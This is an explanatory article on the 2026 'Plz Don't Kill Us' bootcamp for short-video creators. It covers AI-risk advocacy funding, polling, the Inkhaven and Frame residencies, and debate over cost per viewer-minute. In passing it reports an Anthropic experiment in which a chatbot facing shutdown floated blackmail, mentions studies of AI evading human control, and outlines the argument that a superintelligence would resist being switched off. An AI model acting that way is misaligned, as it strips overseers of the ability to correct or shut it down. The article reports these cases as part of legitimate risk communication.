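# Plz Don't Kill Us, the 2026 Bootcamp That Recruited Influencers to Talk About AI Risk

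## Why AI safety groups began to recruit social media creators

Plz Don't Kill Us (PDKU, written "plzdontkillus" on its website) was a free, month-long bootcamp in Berkeley, California, in July 2026 for people who make short online videos. Nearly 60 creators moved in, and each had to post one video a day, on any subject, or leave. The organisers think AI may destroy humanity, and they wanted more people with an audience, or some chance of getting one, to talk about this risk.

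A creator is anyone who builds an audience by publishing on social media. "Influencer" means much the same thing but emphasizes the person's sway over that audience. Short-form videos are the vertical clips, usually under about three minutes long, that fill TikTok, Instagram Reels and YouTube Shorts. They were an unusual format for the AI safety movement, which works to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. For most of its history, the movement had talked to researchers, donors and officials, often through very long blog posts.

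### The claim about superintelligence

The fear is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. The argument is roughly that developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and nobody can reliably tell from a finished system what it will aim for in situations that the training never covered. While systems are weak, developers can fix mistakes in those aims. Once a system can outplan every human institution, the same mistakes may be impossible to fix, because almost any aim is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody around who can switch the system off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has made similar arguments for about twenty years, wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that if somebody builds a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expects every human being to die shortly afterwards. People in the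 field call this an existential risk, or x-risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future.

Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Hundreds of AI scientists and company leaders signed a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a University College London survey of over 4,000 AI researchers suggests they mostly do not share this worry.

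### The people and the money

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit and one of the oldest organisations working on the problem, and Nate Soares is its president. In 2025 the two published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers whose title states its thesis. MIRI partly funded PDKU, according to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, a reporter's account of visits to the bootcamp.

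Much of the movement's money comes from a few technology fortunes. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants to groups working on existential risk. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gives through Coefficient Giving.

The bootcamp took place at Lighthaven, a former hotel that is now a conference centre and gathering place for the rationalist community. That community grew up around LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning well, where a good deal of the early writing on human extinction from AI appeared. Two of its better-known members, Aella and Ronny Fernandez, started PDKU. Aella is a writer, amateur data scientist and sex worker with a large online following. When Transformer asked Fernandez for a job title, the reply was "anthropomorphic raccoon of Lighthaven". A third organiser, keltan, works at MIRI and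 prefers his name in lowercase.

### From elite institutions to everyone else

For about a decade, wealthy donors paid nonprofits and other grantees to persuade elite institutions that the risk from AI was serious. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 Washington Post story republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, estimates that the donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars. The money trained people who went to work in AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

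AI safety groups had chosen not to involve the public. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, insiders saw little point in explaining advanced AI to people who do not draft policy. They also feared that publicity would set off the race they hoped to prevent. They could point to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller whose warning helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

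Some insiders had doubts about this well before safety groups began paying TikTok creators. When 17 prominent AI safety experts were surveyed around 2024 about what the community was getting wrong, their main complaints were overly theoretical argument and insularity. Richard Ngo, a researcher who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, answered that outsiders had trouble knowing how far to trust a movement that relied so much on fundraising and back-room deals.

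By 2025 the case for keeping quiet had weakened a good deal, because the AI race was under way regardless. AI companies and investors were also fighting regulation by funding super PACs, American committees that can spend without limit on elections. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who runs the research nonprofit Palisade, had come to think that there were now plenty of studies of AI evading human control but too few people who could explain them. Ordinary voters were also turning against AI companies for reasons of their own. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that no other issue had Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders on the same side.

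So the groups began appealing to the public, some of them rather late. For decades, Yudkowsky and Soares had treated mass persuasion as a distraction. In February 2026 they met Senator Sanders at MIRI's offices, and in March Soares spoke at a street protest in San Francisco. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend the most. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced up to $8 million of advertising, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

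Some people in the field doubted that this was wise. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, argues that a popular movement will drop existential risk as it takes up everyone's other complaints. He adds that the field's real assets are expert credibility and vague public goodwill towards regulation, and that a clumsy campaign could damage both. The Future of Life Institute's advertising gives his argument some support, since Hardin writes about jobs, children and the dignity of manual work but never mentions extinction. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the constituencies who organise will decide what the law contains. McCoy seems right that staying out has drawbacks, but his reply does not address Leicht's worry that existential risk will be dropped in favour of other concerns.

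### What the public was worried about

The groups going public had a problem with their message. The best-known evidence comes from the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries in June 2025. *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reports that 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about mass unemployment. When asked about society's problems in general, people ranked AI itself well below war, climate change and unemployment.

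A second study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), compared messages about existential risk with messages on other themes. It tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages each about jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. This method forces a trade-off, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets people mark everything as important. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last.

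The test measured which messages people thought would move them to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. It did not measure how frightened they were, so press accounts overstate the result a little when they say, as they usually do, that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI. The same paper cites polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Three messages per theme is also a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction. The result varied by age, with existential risk ranking fourth of six themes among 18-to-24-year-olds, which matters for anyone considering using TikTok.

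Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons for the poor results: people push away reminders of their own death; they underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of rapidly self-improving AI feels unreal to them; and they engage most with things they can relate to their own lives, which nobody can do with an AI takeover. They advise campaigning on jobs and children to build demand for regulation. But the three explanations come from general psychology, and the message test did not check any of them.

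Polls from 2026 show more fear of AI than Seismic's account suggests. The closest thing to an update is Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, in which 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival and 38% were very concerned. When asked to choose, however, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Jobs are still the most common answer when a survey asks for people's main fear, as TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reported in August.

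None of these polls repeats Seismic's test, so they cannot show whether existential risk still ranks last. They do suggest that it was never a fringe worry, though people ranked more immediate ones above it. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) links the autumn's burst of concern about losing control of AI to news of the OpenAI hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, so the rise should not be credited to creators.

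### Paying for other people's audiences

The groups first tried sponsorship, paying channels that already had an audience to cover AI risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer published the most quoted figures, those of ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence.

| What ControlAI did | Views |
|---|---|
| All videos on its own YouTube channel, 2025 and 2026 | just over 8,000 |
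| One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator, 2025 | 1.6 million |
| One sponsored episode of SciShow, a popular science channel | 1.8 million |

A single sponsored video drew about 200 times as many views as everything ControlAI itself had posted over the period. Andrea Miotti, who founded the group, called the problem a "massive awareness gap" and said people now get their information from creators.

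The gap is so large partly because the baseline is a channel that hardly anyone watches, which almost any established channel would beat. Most SciShow viewers presumably would have watched whatever the channel put out that week. View counts also don't show whether viewers stayed to the end or believed any of the video, and the comparison leaves out what ControlAI paid. Advocates knew about these limits, and in 2025 some began to compare channels by quality-adjusted viewer-minutes, which measure time watched, weighted for the viewer and the message.

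The Future of Life Institute spread its money more widely, launching a digital media accelerator in 2025 that had funded 30 projects by April 2026. It planned to spend $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year, a small sum compared with its advertising campaign. On its *Digital Media Accelerator* page, the institute asks for creators who already have a following and would work AI risk into their regular output. Its examples include a TikTok account with daily AI news and a podcast on progress towards human-level AI. Creators must disclose the funding to their audiences.

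Creators who accepted sponsorship did not necessarily agree with the sponsor. Hank Green, the author and YouTuber behind SciShow, made the paid episode with ControlAI and then told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he called himself a very optimistic person. He said he wanted to expose his viewers to a range of views, and pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel, including one with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and others with critics of AI company hype. The sponsor got 1.8 million views, but no promise that Green would return to the subject or take its side if he did.

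A second limit was that the creators the groups approached were mostly science educators or people who already posted about AI, and their viewers tended to resemble people already in the movement. Fernandez (2026) writes in *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk* that even the AI safety channels he admires still reach mostly male, technically minded people in their late twenties and early thirties. He and Aella wanted creators who were younger, more often female and more likely to have studied the humanities. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for experienced video makers, had also begun to look for creators like these. One of its fellows, Janet Oganah, had a TikTok audience that was about 70% women, with many viewers from the African diaspora.

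A drawback of seeking wider reach is that YouTube rewards more alarming titles, as a video by Drew Spartz, who runs a channel on AI risk called Species, shows fairly clearly. The video covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot facing shutdown had floated the idea of blackmail. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that it did poorly at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", which he took from a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

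Fernandez, who founded the TikTok bootcamp, worries that a flood of weaker videos could harm the cause, because sceptics judge a cause by the average argument they meet. He describes his own side as promoters of a kind of moral panic, and thinks they therefore owe the public unusually careful arguments. He writes that he was eventually convinced by modelling the trade-off explicitly. He pictures a curve of reach against soundness of reasoning, and says the best point is unlikely to lie at either end. He also argues that if private companies are gambling with everyone's lives, more people ought to know. That is hard to dispute for anyone who accepts that companies are taking this gamble, but it does not ease the worry about weaker videos for anyone who doesn't.

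## How advocates put a value on a video in 2025

Funders could not judge from view counts alone whether a YouTube channel or a TikTok account was the better buy. In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to put both on one scale in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* Chen runs Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, and Abramovitch gives out grants through it. They followed the example of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes its spreadsheets so donors can check the assumptions and put in their own. As far as Abramovitch knew, nobody had done this publicly for AI safety videos before.

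Manifund had a stake in the answer, since it had already funded AI safety videos and was considering funding more. But the two men posted their spreadsheet along with their conclusions, and the people they had ranked soon disputed it in the comments.

### The formula

The unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, or QAVM. A viewer-minute is one minute of video watched by one person, and the adjustment multiplies it by three weights:

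QAVM = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give plain viewer-minutes. Abramovitch collected views and lengths from YouTube with a script and assumed that people watch 33% of a video, unless the creator sent real figures.

Qa is the quality of the audience. It starts at 1 for a person picked at random from the world and rises for viewers who have more influence, money or talent, or who are at a turning point in their careers. An audience of only the US president might score a billion. In practice, Abramovitch gave every channel at least 2, because people with internet access and free time are better placed than the world average. He gave 12 to Robert Miles, who has made technical explainers about AI safety for around ten years. He also wanted the weight to favour people in computer science and mathematics. Fernandez and Aella wanted nearly the opposite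 audience, so a funder who used these weights unchanged would have scored PDKU lower for reaching its intended audience.

Qf, the fidelity of the message, covers both how well a video gets its point across and how important the point is. An average minute of Miles's videos is the reference and scores 1. A video scores 0.25 if someone would trade four minutes of it for one minute of Miles's. No other channel scored above about 0.5.

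Qm is how closely a video's message matches what the funder wants said, from 1 for the ideal message to −1 for its opposite. Abramovitch's example is a funder who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety and cares half as much about pausing AI. A video calling for a pause would score 0.5, and one calling for faster AI development might score −1. A video on an unrelated subject would presumably score about zero, which matters for a bootcamp where people could post on any subject.

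Here is a worked example, in which every number in the last column is invented.

| Term | Usual range | Invented video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | any | 300,000 |
| Length | any | 12 minutes |
| Share watched | one third by default | one third |
| Qa, audience | 0.1 to 100, mostly 1 to 10 | 4 |
| Qf, fidelity | 0.01 to 10 | 0.5 |
| Qm, alignment of message | −1 to 1 | 0.75 |

The first three rows multiply to 1.2 million viewer-minutes, and the weights multiply to 1.5, which gives 1.8 million QAVM. If the video cost $12,000, it produced 150 QAVM per dollar. If the funder thought slightly better of the audience and set Qa at 8, the same video with the same viewers would score 300 QAVM per dollar.

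In calculating cost, Abramovitch and Chen included creators' unpaid hours at a market salary, since otherwise anyone could look efficient for a while by not paying themselves. They also subtracted whatever a channel earned from advertising and sponsors.

### What a dollar bought

Good AI safety channels produced roughly 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar, or two and a half to five hours of weighted attention. Abramovitch and Chen compared this with some cruder ways of buying attention.

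| Method | Assumption | Result per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Pay people the global average income to watch | about $6 an hour | 10 viewer-minutes |
| Pay YouTube to promote an existing video | $0.03 for a view of about 15 seconds | about 8 viewer-minutes |
| Buy a 30-second Super Bowl advert | $8 million to reach 120 million people | about 8 viewer-minutes, or 24 QAVM if US viewers count triple |

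The almost twentyfold gap between a good channel (150) and paid promotion (8) isn't a like-for-like comparison, because only the channel's figure includes the quality weights. The Super Bowl row is the only benchmark that includes a weight, and the channels' advantage there is roughly six to twelve times. The benchmarks also leave out the cost of making the advert, which makes them look better. Most of the gap would probably remain without any weights. Mox, a San Francisco venue where Manifund was considering a fellowship for creators, used the estimate in its pitch to applicants and quoted about 120 unweighted viewer-minutes per dollar.

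A bigger problem for anyone planning a bootcamp is that the figures cover only channels that had survived long enough for someone to name them. Jamie Harris, one of the commenters, pointed out that judging video-making as a strategy means also counting the efforts that collapsed or never found an audience. A month-long programme for people who mostly have yet to build an audience would surely include many such failures, which the 150 to 300 range leaves out. The figures are also averages over past spending, so they don't show what the next dollar would buy.

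AI in Context, a channel run by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, scored well in the ranking after spending about $126,000 on one video, including staff time, although Chen had expected cheap, low-effort videos to win. Chana Messinger, who works on the channel, warned that it had really made only one video and that the next would probably do less well. Rational Animations, an animation channel, had the most views but ranked eighth because it had spent about $4.4 million, more than all the others combined.

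Drew Spartz's channel and *Cognitive Revolution*, an interview podcast, ranked highest, and both earn money from their videos. The podcast's position is uncertain because its score depends on how its host's time is valued. The host told Abramovitch that the podcast had cost about $500,000 over two years, half of it his own pay, and had taken in $500,000. On those numbers the net cost is zero and the score is infinite. Abramovitch got a finite score by valuing the host's time at $250,000 a year, twice what he had been paid, which raised the net cost to $250,000. He admitted that the case somewhat broke his formulas.

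The finding about length matters most for PDKU. Abramovitch and Chen wrote that channels that earn money and well-produced videos of five to 30 minutes gave the best value, while long podcasts and short-form videos did worse. *Cognitive Revolution*, a long podcast, was an exception and ranked near the top of the table. The evidence on short-form video seems to have come from a single TikTok account.

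### The TikTok correction

The account belonged to Michaël Trazzi, who hosts a YouTube channel of AI interviews called The Inside View. In the summer of 2025 he began posting about one TikTok a day, mostly clips from other people's interviews, and a Manifund grant paid for part of the work. The spreadsheet gave him a score of 18 per dollar. Trazzi replied that its figure for his viewer-minutes was too low by a factor of ten and its figure for his costs was too high. The spreadsheet listed $24,000, but he said he had worked four weeks on the grant at $2,000 a week, for a total of $8,000. He got a score of 389 per dollar with his own numbers.

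Trazzi was largely right about the minutes, which Abramovitch had estimated from view counts Trazzi gave him. But Abramovitch stood by his approach to cost and thought $24,000 was slightly too low. He counted unpaid time as a cost for everyone, and Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks, so he thought the figure should be $26,000. Trazzi accepted this for the sake of argument, put his total at 4.15 million minutes, and calculated 160 minutes per dollar.

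Trazzi first described the 18 and the 389 as quality-adjusted, but the arithmetic only works if they are plain viewer-minutes, as he later called them. They still had to be weighted, and the two men's weights differed by another factor of ten. Abramovitch had given the account an overall weight of 0.1, mainly because he thought clips of other people's podcasts convey a message badly and reach a weaker audience. Trazzi reviewed his ten most successful clips and arrived at 1.0.

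| Trazzi's TikTok account | Viewer-minutes per dollar | QAVM per dollar at weight 0.1 | QAVM per dollar at weight 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original spreadsheet | 18 | about 2 | 18 |
| Trazzi's first correction | 389 | 39 | 389 |
| Corrected minutes, $26,000 cost | 160 | 16 | 160 |

Even after the two sides mostly agreed on the facts, the same clips could be a worse buy than a Super Bowl advert or as good a buy as a respectable YouTube channel. The result depended on a judgment about TikTok viewers and podcast clips that neither man had tested on viewers.

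Trazzi reported that 88% of his TikTok audience was over 25 and 61% over 35, which is older than most people would guess, and that more than half lived in rich English-speaking countries. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought that Trazzi's YouTube weight was unfairly low but that 0.1 might be reasonable for TikTok, where he imagined most people scrolling idly past. He also objected to the 0.9 that Trazzi had given his own clips for fidelity. Trazzi halved that score because Abramovitch had given a whole podcast like *Cognitive Revolution* only 0.5.

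Other rows in the spreadsheet changed too. It had listed 17 million views for the Future of Life Institute's podcast, but that was the total for the institute's whole YouTube channel. Trazzi put the podcast's own views closer to 1 million. Miles, the best-known person on the list, calculated that the post had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8. The estimate had left out his videos with another channel, Computerphile, which accounted for most of his watch time. It had also listed his costs as $1 million, though he had received about $300,000 in grants. His correction to the costs is disputable, since the $1 million was meant to cover ten years of his time, paid or not, but his original score was probably still several times too low.

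Miles's audience weight is also questionable. Abramovitch had asked about 50 people, mostly ones he ran into at Mox or at a regular social evening, which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of him. Trazzi answered that Miles comes to mind first because he was the first. There is also a time lag, because most people who now work in AI safety discovered it years ago, before there were AI safety TikToks.

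### Whether later minutes count for less

A more basic objection remains even with corrected data: the formula values a viewer's sixtieth minute as much as the first. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one, since a sensible video puts the most important things first. Under the formula, the hour-long video scores higher, with 240 million minutes watched to the short one's 200 million. He argued that short videos therefore ranked low because of the unit chosen, and that funders could learn little about the videos from the ranking.

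Abramovitch partly agreed. He wasn't sure about Kaufman's case, but he was fairly sure he would prefer 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour to 100 million watching for two minutes. The first option totals 300 to 360 million minutes and the second 200 million, so he discounts later minutes a little, but he thought the discount was small enough to ignore.

Michael Dickens, who builds cost-effectiveness models, suggested valuing a view by the logarithm of the minutes watched, so that each doubling of the time adds about the same amount. If one is added to the minutes first, to keep very short views from having a negative value, an hour is worth about 3.7 times as much as two minutes, compared with 30 times under the original formula. Kaufman's short video then comes out ahead by a factor of nearly seven. Abramovitch rejected the logarithm, arguing that people scroll passively through short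 clips for hours.

Dickens also re-ranked the channels by views per dollar. Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217, and AI in Context came second with 36. This measure favors short videos too much, since a TikTok view may last a couple of seconds. As a compromise, he took the geometric mean of the two rankings, which put AI in Context first and TikTok fifth. But he used the original, mistaken figure for TikTok minutes, and with Trazzi's later figures the account would lead that list as well.

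Nobody in the exchange had measured how fast the value of a minute falls. Chen said he would love to see estimates, but that creators can't tell how many different people are behind their views, which makes the discount hard to apply even if someone estimated it. Abramovitch eventually said he wanted to make only "a very weak claim" for videos of five to 30 minutes, because the sample was too small. That claim is much weaker than the post's summary, and probably about right.

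### From watching to acting

A commenter called lilly asked why anyone should care about viewer-minutes. Health economists count years of healthy life because those matter in themselves, whereas a minute of watching only matters if it leads to something else. She compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bednets a charity hands out without checking how many cases of malaria they prevent.

Abramovitch wrote in his replies that he wanted to buy thought, career changes, protests and letters to the government, and that he used minutes as a stand-in for them. Trazzi considered this a revealing admission and argued that, if action is the aim, a creator missing from the list should rank first.

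That creator was Siliconversations, then a fairly small YouTube channel. In May 2025 it released a video on how to email your representatives about AI risk in 17 seconds, using a tool built by ControlAI. Trazzi reports that the video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. ControlAI also worked with the much bigger Rational Animations on a video that drew about 1.4 million views, and people at both organisations told him it produced far fewer emails. If it produced fewer than 2,000, the rate was under 0.15%.

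Trazzi's explanation is that Siliconversations spent the whole video on a call to action, a specific request to viewers, while most creators talk about AI risk in general and leave a link underneath. The comparison supports him, though it involves only two videos with different audiences. The count is also of emails rather than senders, and one viewer may have written to several politicians. Sending a form email is one of the easiest political acts, and nobody has shown what these emails achieved.

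He proposed replacing minutes with actions:

quality-adjusted views = views × Qa × Qf × Qm × successful calls to action per view

Since views times actions per view equals the number of actions, this means counting actions and weighting them. It would address lilly's complaint, or at least come closer to what funders want. It would also give zero to any video without a call to action, and Trazzi conceded that such a video might be the first step in a career change that takes years. He came to prefer comparing creators with others of the same kind, and placed short clips at the start of a path to podcasts and explainers.

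The sharpest disagreement for a project like PDKU was over whether short clips can get viewers to act. Spartz wrote that he had decided against making them because short-form creators "famously have very little ability to influence their audience". He said they can't get people to buy a product or join a chat group, let alone a protest. As evidence, he cited what advertisers pay. A thousand views of a long YouTube video earn roughly $3 to $10, and he put short-form views at 10 to 100 times less.

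Spartz makes long videos and ranked near the top, so he had an interest in the outcome, but he also knows the business, and advertisers have a financial reason to value views accurately. The prices are per view, however. Someone who watches a third of a ten-minute video spends about 13 times as long on it as someone who watches a clip for 15 seconds. At the low end of Spartz's range, then, advertisers pay about as much for a minute of short-form viewing as for a minute of long-form viewing. His point holds at the high end, where they pay far less for the short-form minute.

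Matt Brooks made the best case in the thread for short clips. He thinks almost nobody acts on any single video, long or short (though the Siliconversations emails are a counterexample), but a clip can make the idea familiar and lead the platform to show that viewer more of the same. He argued that most people who sit through a half-hour video on AI risk are already convinced, while a TikTok may be the only thing on the subject that a viewer ever sees. Trazzi's most popular clip had 1.4 million views, and about 217,000 people watched it to the end. It also brought the account 11,000 followers, which is under 1% of viewers but a lot of people for one clip. We don't know whether they later did anything about AI.

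Surveys could answer part of this. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which works mostly through newspapers and magazines, said the group surveys people to find out how many change their minds about whether AI is an existential risk, and that on average 22% do and stay persuaded. Study participants presumably pay closer attention than TikTok viewers, so the rate on TikTok is probably lower. On Manifund, a Berkeley economics student asked for $14,800 to test the QAVM weights on real viewers, with eight watch parties of ten people each and paid raters to score about 50 videos. No results seem to have been published.

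No second round of estimates followed. Before the YouTube post appeared, Dickens had warned in an answer to Trazzi's *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025) that any such model would need made-up inputs and that changing them would radically change the results. On 27 April 2026, the month in which Aella and Fernandez announced PDKU, another reader asked Chen under the same question whether Manifund had published anything. Chen pointed to the YouTube post and said that Manifund had nothing else like it in the pipeline.

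## Two earlier residencies, for bloggers and for video makers

Other people had already tried both parts of the idea when Aella and Fernandez announced PDKU in April 2026. A residency called Inkhaven had made bloggers publish every day or leave. The Frame Fellowship had brought video makers to San Francisco for two months to learn to talk about AI risk.

### Inkhaven and the daily rule

Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs Lighthaven, held the first Inkhaven there in November 2025. Ben Pace, its organiser, had aimed for about 30 residents and got 41. Each had to publish a post of at least 500 words, on any subject, every day that month. Residents paid to attend, and anyone who missed a day would have to leave, as Pace explains in *5 Things I Learned After 10 Days of Inkhaven*.

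Pace gave his reasons in the announcement, *The Inkhaven Residency* (2025). He had watched fellowships lasting months or even years produce almost nothing for the public to read. He also thought regular publishing stops writers from fooling themselves about how good their work would be if they ever finished it. His model was NaNoWriMo, a yearly challenge to draft a novel in November, where it's obvious who has succeeded. The announcement opens with a remark by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, that new bloggers who post every day nearly always get good or get somewhere. But Alexander was talking about people who post daily because they want to, and forcing everyone to do it could have a different effect.

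Some readers had doubts about Inkhaven before it started. One predicted that it would suit people with a backlog of ideas but do little for anyone trying to work out something new, since a daily deadline favours whatever is quick to explain. Another had done NaNoWriMo as a teenager and hated one year so much that they didn't want to write fiction for a long time afterwards. Austin Chen of Manifund asked about the fee, pointing out that most fellowships pay their participants and that charging might keep out writers who couldn't afford it. Pace replied that an organiser gets more direct feedback when the people using a service also pay for it. Inkhaven did offer some scholarships.

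No Inkhaven resident failed. *Looking back on Inkhaven* (2025), by the resident Signore Galilei, puts the residents' total output at a million words, or a little over 800 per post. Monthly posts on LessWrong rose from 477 to 749, according to *Metric Haven*, although most residents published on Substack.

The residents were less sure about the quality. Thirty-six of them answered a survey, which Pace wrote up in *A Statistical Analysis of Inkhaven*. They gave the format of 30 posts in 30 days an average of 6.4 out of 10, and as a group they thought it was about as good as they had expected. One admitted to publishing "a lot of garbage filler". Another held back most of the most sensitive posts because a day wasn't long enough to write them carefully. That complaint seems the most relevant to PDKU, since human extinction also needs careful treatment.

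Writers who liked the rule noticed similar problems. *Inkhaven*, a resident's list of memories, credits the posting requirement with making everything else work, but complains that it led people to split long posts into short pieces. *Inkhaven Retrospective*, by a writer who also mentored residents, describes quickly writing "sacrifice posts" to save time for a few ambitious ones.

Pace refused to loosen the daily posting rule during the residency. In *5 Things I Learned After 10 Days of Inkhaven*, he reports saying no to everyone who suggested a post every two or three days. But he had doubts, and the first question in his *8 Questions for the Future of Inkhaven*, also from day ten, is whether daily was the right frequency.

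The rule clearly got people to publish. It is harder to say whether readers gained anything, because the survey covered only the writers. The residents had also paid to be there, which gave them a reason to finish, so a free programme might not match their completion rate.

A second Inkhaven followed in April 2026. Slime Mold Time Mold's *Links for April 2026* (2026) reports about 55 residents and a single missed deadline. *Opinionated advice on doing Inkhaven*, apparently about the same cohort, describes a resident who posted at 12:02 and had to leave. The others put him in stocks, held a trial and let him back in. A second resident failed to post and went home, partly for personal reasons. The two accounts differ slightly on how many residents missed the deadline, but it was at most a couple out of about 55.

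### Whether PDKU took the rule from Inkhaven

PDKU's rules are nearly identical to Inkhaven's, including the midnight deadline, and it used the same building. The second Inkhaven was under way there when Aella and Fernandez announced PDKU. The organisers probably didn't come up with the rules independently.

However, neither Transformer nor Fernandez's essay mentions Inkhaven. In *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk*, Fernandez traces the project to consulting that Aella did for a more conventional AI risk group, which convinced her that she could do better. He considers the objection that a blogging fellowship would be wiser, and answers it with an argument about reach. Alexander, who mentored at Inkhaven, doesn't make the connection either. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 431* only introduces PDKU as "the short-form-video arm of our conspiracy". The organisers very probably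 borrowed the rule, but none of them seems to have confirmed it publicly.

Someone else openly copied the format with *The Vidhaven Challenge*, which invited people to post a video a day through June 2026, like Inkhaven but without having to fly to Berkeley and pay $4,000. Participants could make up a missed day, and the prize was a picture of a trophy. The organiser later closed the chat server because "nobody really joined". One failed online challenge doesn't prove much, but a daily quota may not attract many people unless participants live together. When Pace asked Inkhaven's residents for the best thing about their month, 19 answers were about the writing and 16 were about the people.

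### From Mox's pitch to the Frame Fellowship

Transformer calls Frame arguably the closest precursor to PDKU. It seems to have grown out of a 2025 pitch in which Mox used the viewer-minute estimates to argue for a fellowship that would find "America's Next Top AI Safety Communicator". Mox wanted to pay twenty fellows to work full-time for three months. The eventual call for applicants, *The Frame Fellowship*, offered only ten places for eight weeks, with flights, housing, meals, a stipend and production costs.

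Akshyae Singh founded Frame with Chen and credits Mox and Manifund for their support. Singh had graduated from UCLA in 2025, read *AI 2027* (a scenario in which AI takes over), and turned down a consulting job to move to the Bay Area. There Singh organised creator campaigns with groups such as the Center for AI Safety. One campaign, with five creators, got more than 2.5 million views. Singh concluded that the field had too few people who could do this work and needed to train more.

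More than 150 people applied, and Frame accepted 11. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes them as experienced creators, including former climate activists and someone who had recently moved over from BookTok, the part of TikTok devoted to books. Most were new to the vocabulary of AI safety. Their mentors included Robert Miles, Drew Spartz and the team behind AI in Context.

The promised support may not have covered everyone. One accepted fellow asked donors on Manifund to pay for travel, accommodation and basic living costs, all of which the call for applicants had seemed to include.

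Frame required 60% of a fellow's output during the eight weeks to be about AI's impact on society, which could mean anything from workplace automation to catastrophe. It did not require daily posts.

| | First Inkhaven | First Frame cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | November 2025 | January to March 2026 |
| Participants | 41 | 11 |
| Who paid | mostly the residents | mostly the programme |
| Required output | one post a day | no daily quota |
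| Subject | anything | 60% on AI and society |
| Total output | at least 1,230 posts | more than 260 pieces |
| Output per person per week | 7 | about 3 |

PDKU combined the daily quota and free choice of subject from the first column with the free places and the purpose of the second.

### What the first cohort achieved

Singh estimates that the 260 or so pieces drew more than 7 million views, an average of about 27,000 each. The typical piece probably got far fewer, because one hit can dominate the average. A commenter on the Vidhaven post had made daily videos alone for about 60 days and reported 2,000 to 5,000 views for ordinary ones and 2 million for the best. If the ordinary ones got 3,500 each, the average would be about 37,000, more than ten times the usual result. Frame's views may be just as unevenly distributed, but we can't tell from only the total and the number of pieces.

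Frame was supposed to produce communicators who would carry on afterwards, so what the fellows did next is a better test than the seven million views. If the aim had been only to buy views, sponsorship might have been simpler. Going by ControlAI's experience, about four sponsored episodes of SciShow would bring as many.

By Singh's count, 60% of the 11 fellows, or six or seven people, later received funding, contracts or partnerships. The backers included the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, the Seismic Foundation and BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety. All of these groups belong to the AI safety movement, and ControlAI was already one of Frame's partners. The figure is therefore decent evidence that AI safety groups wanted to work with the fellows, but much weaker evidence that the public wanted to watch them.

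Singh adds that many fellows' audiences grew between two and twelve times. That is easier from a small base, and one fellow Singh quotes had only about 6,000 followers. Fellows also organised protests and built tools for contacting policymakers, though nobody seems to have reported how many people used the tools.

### Advice from the closing event

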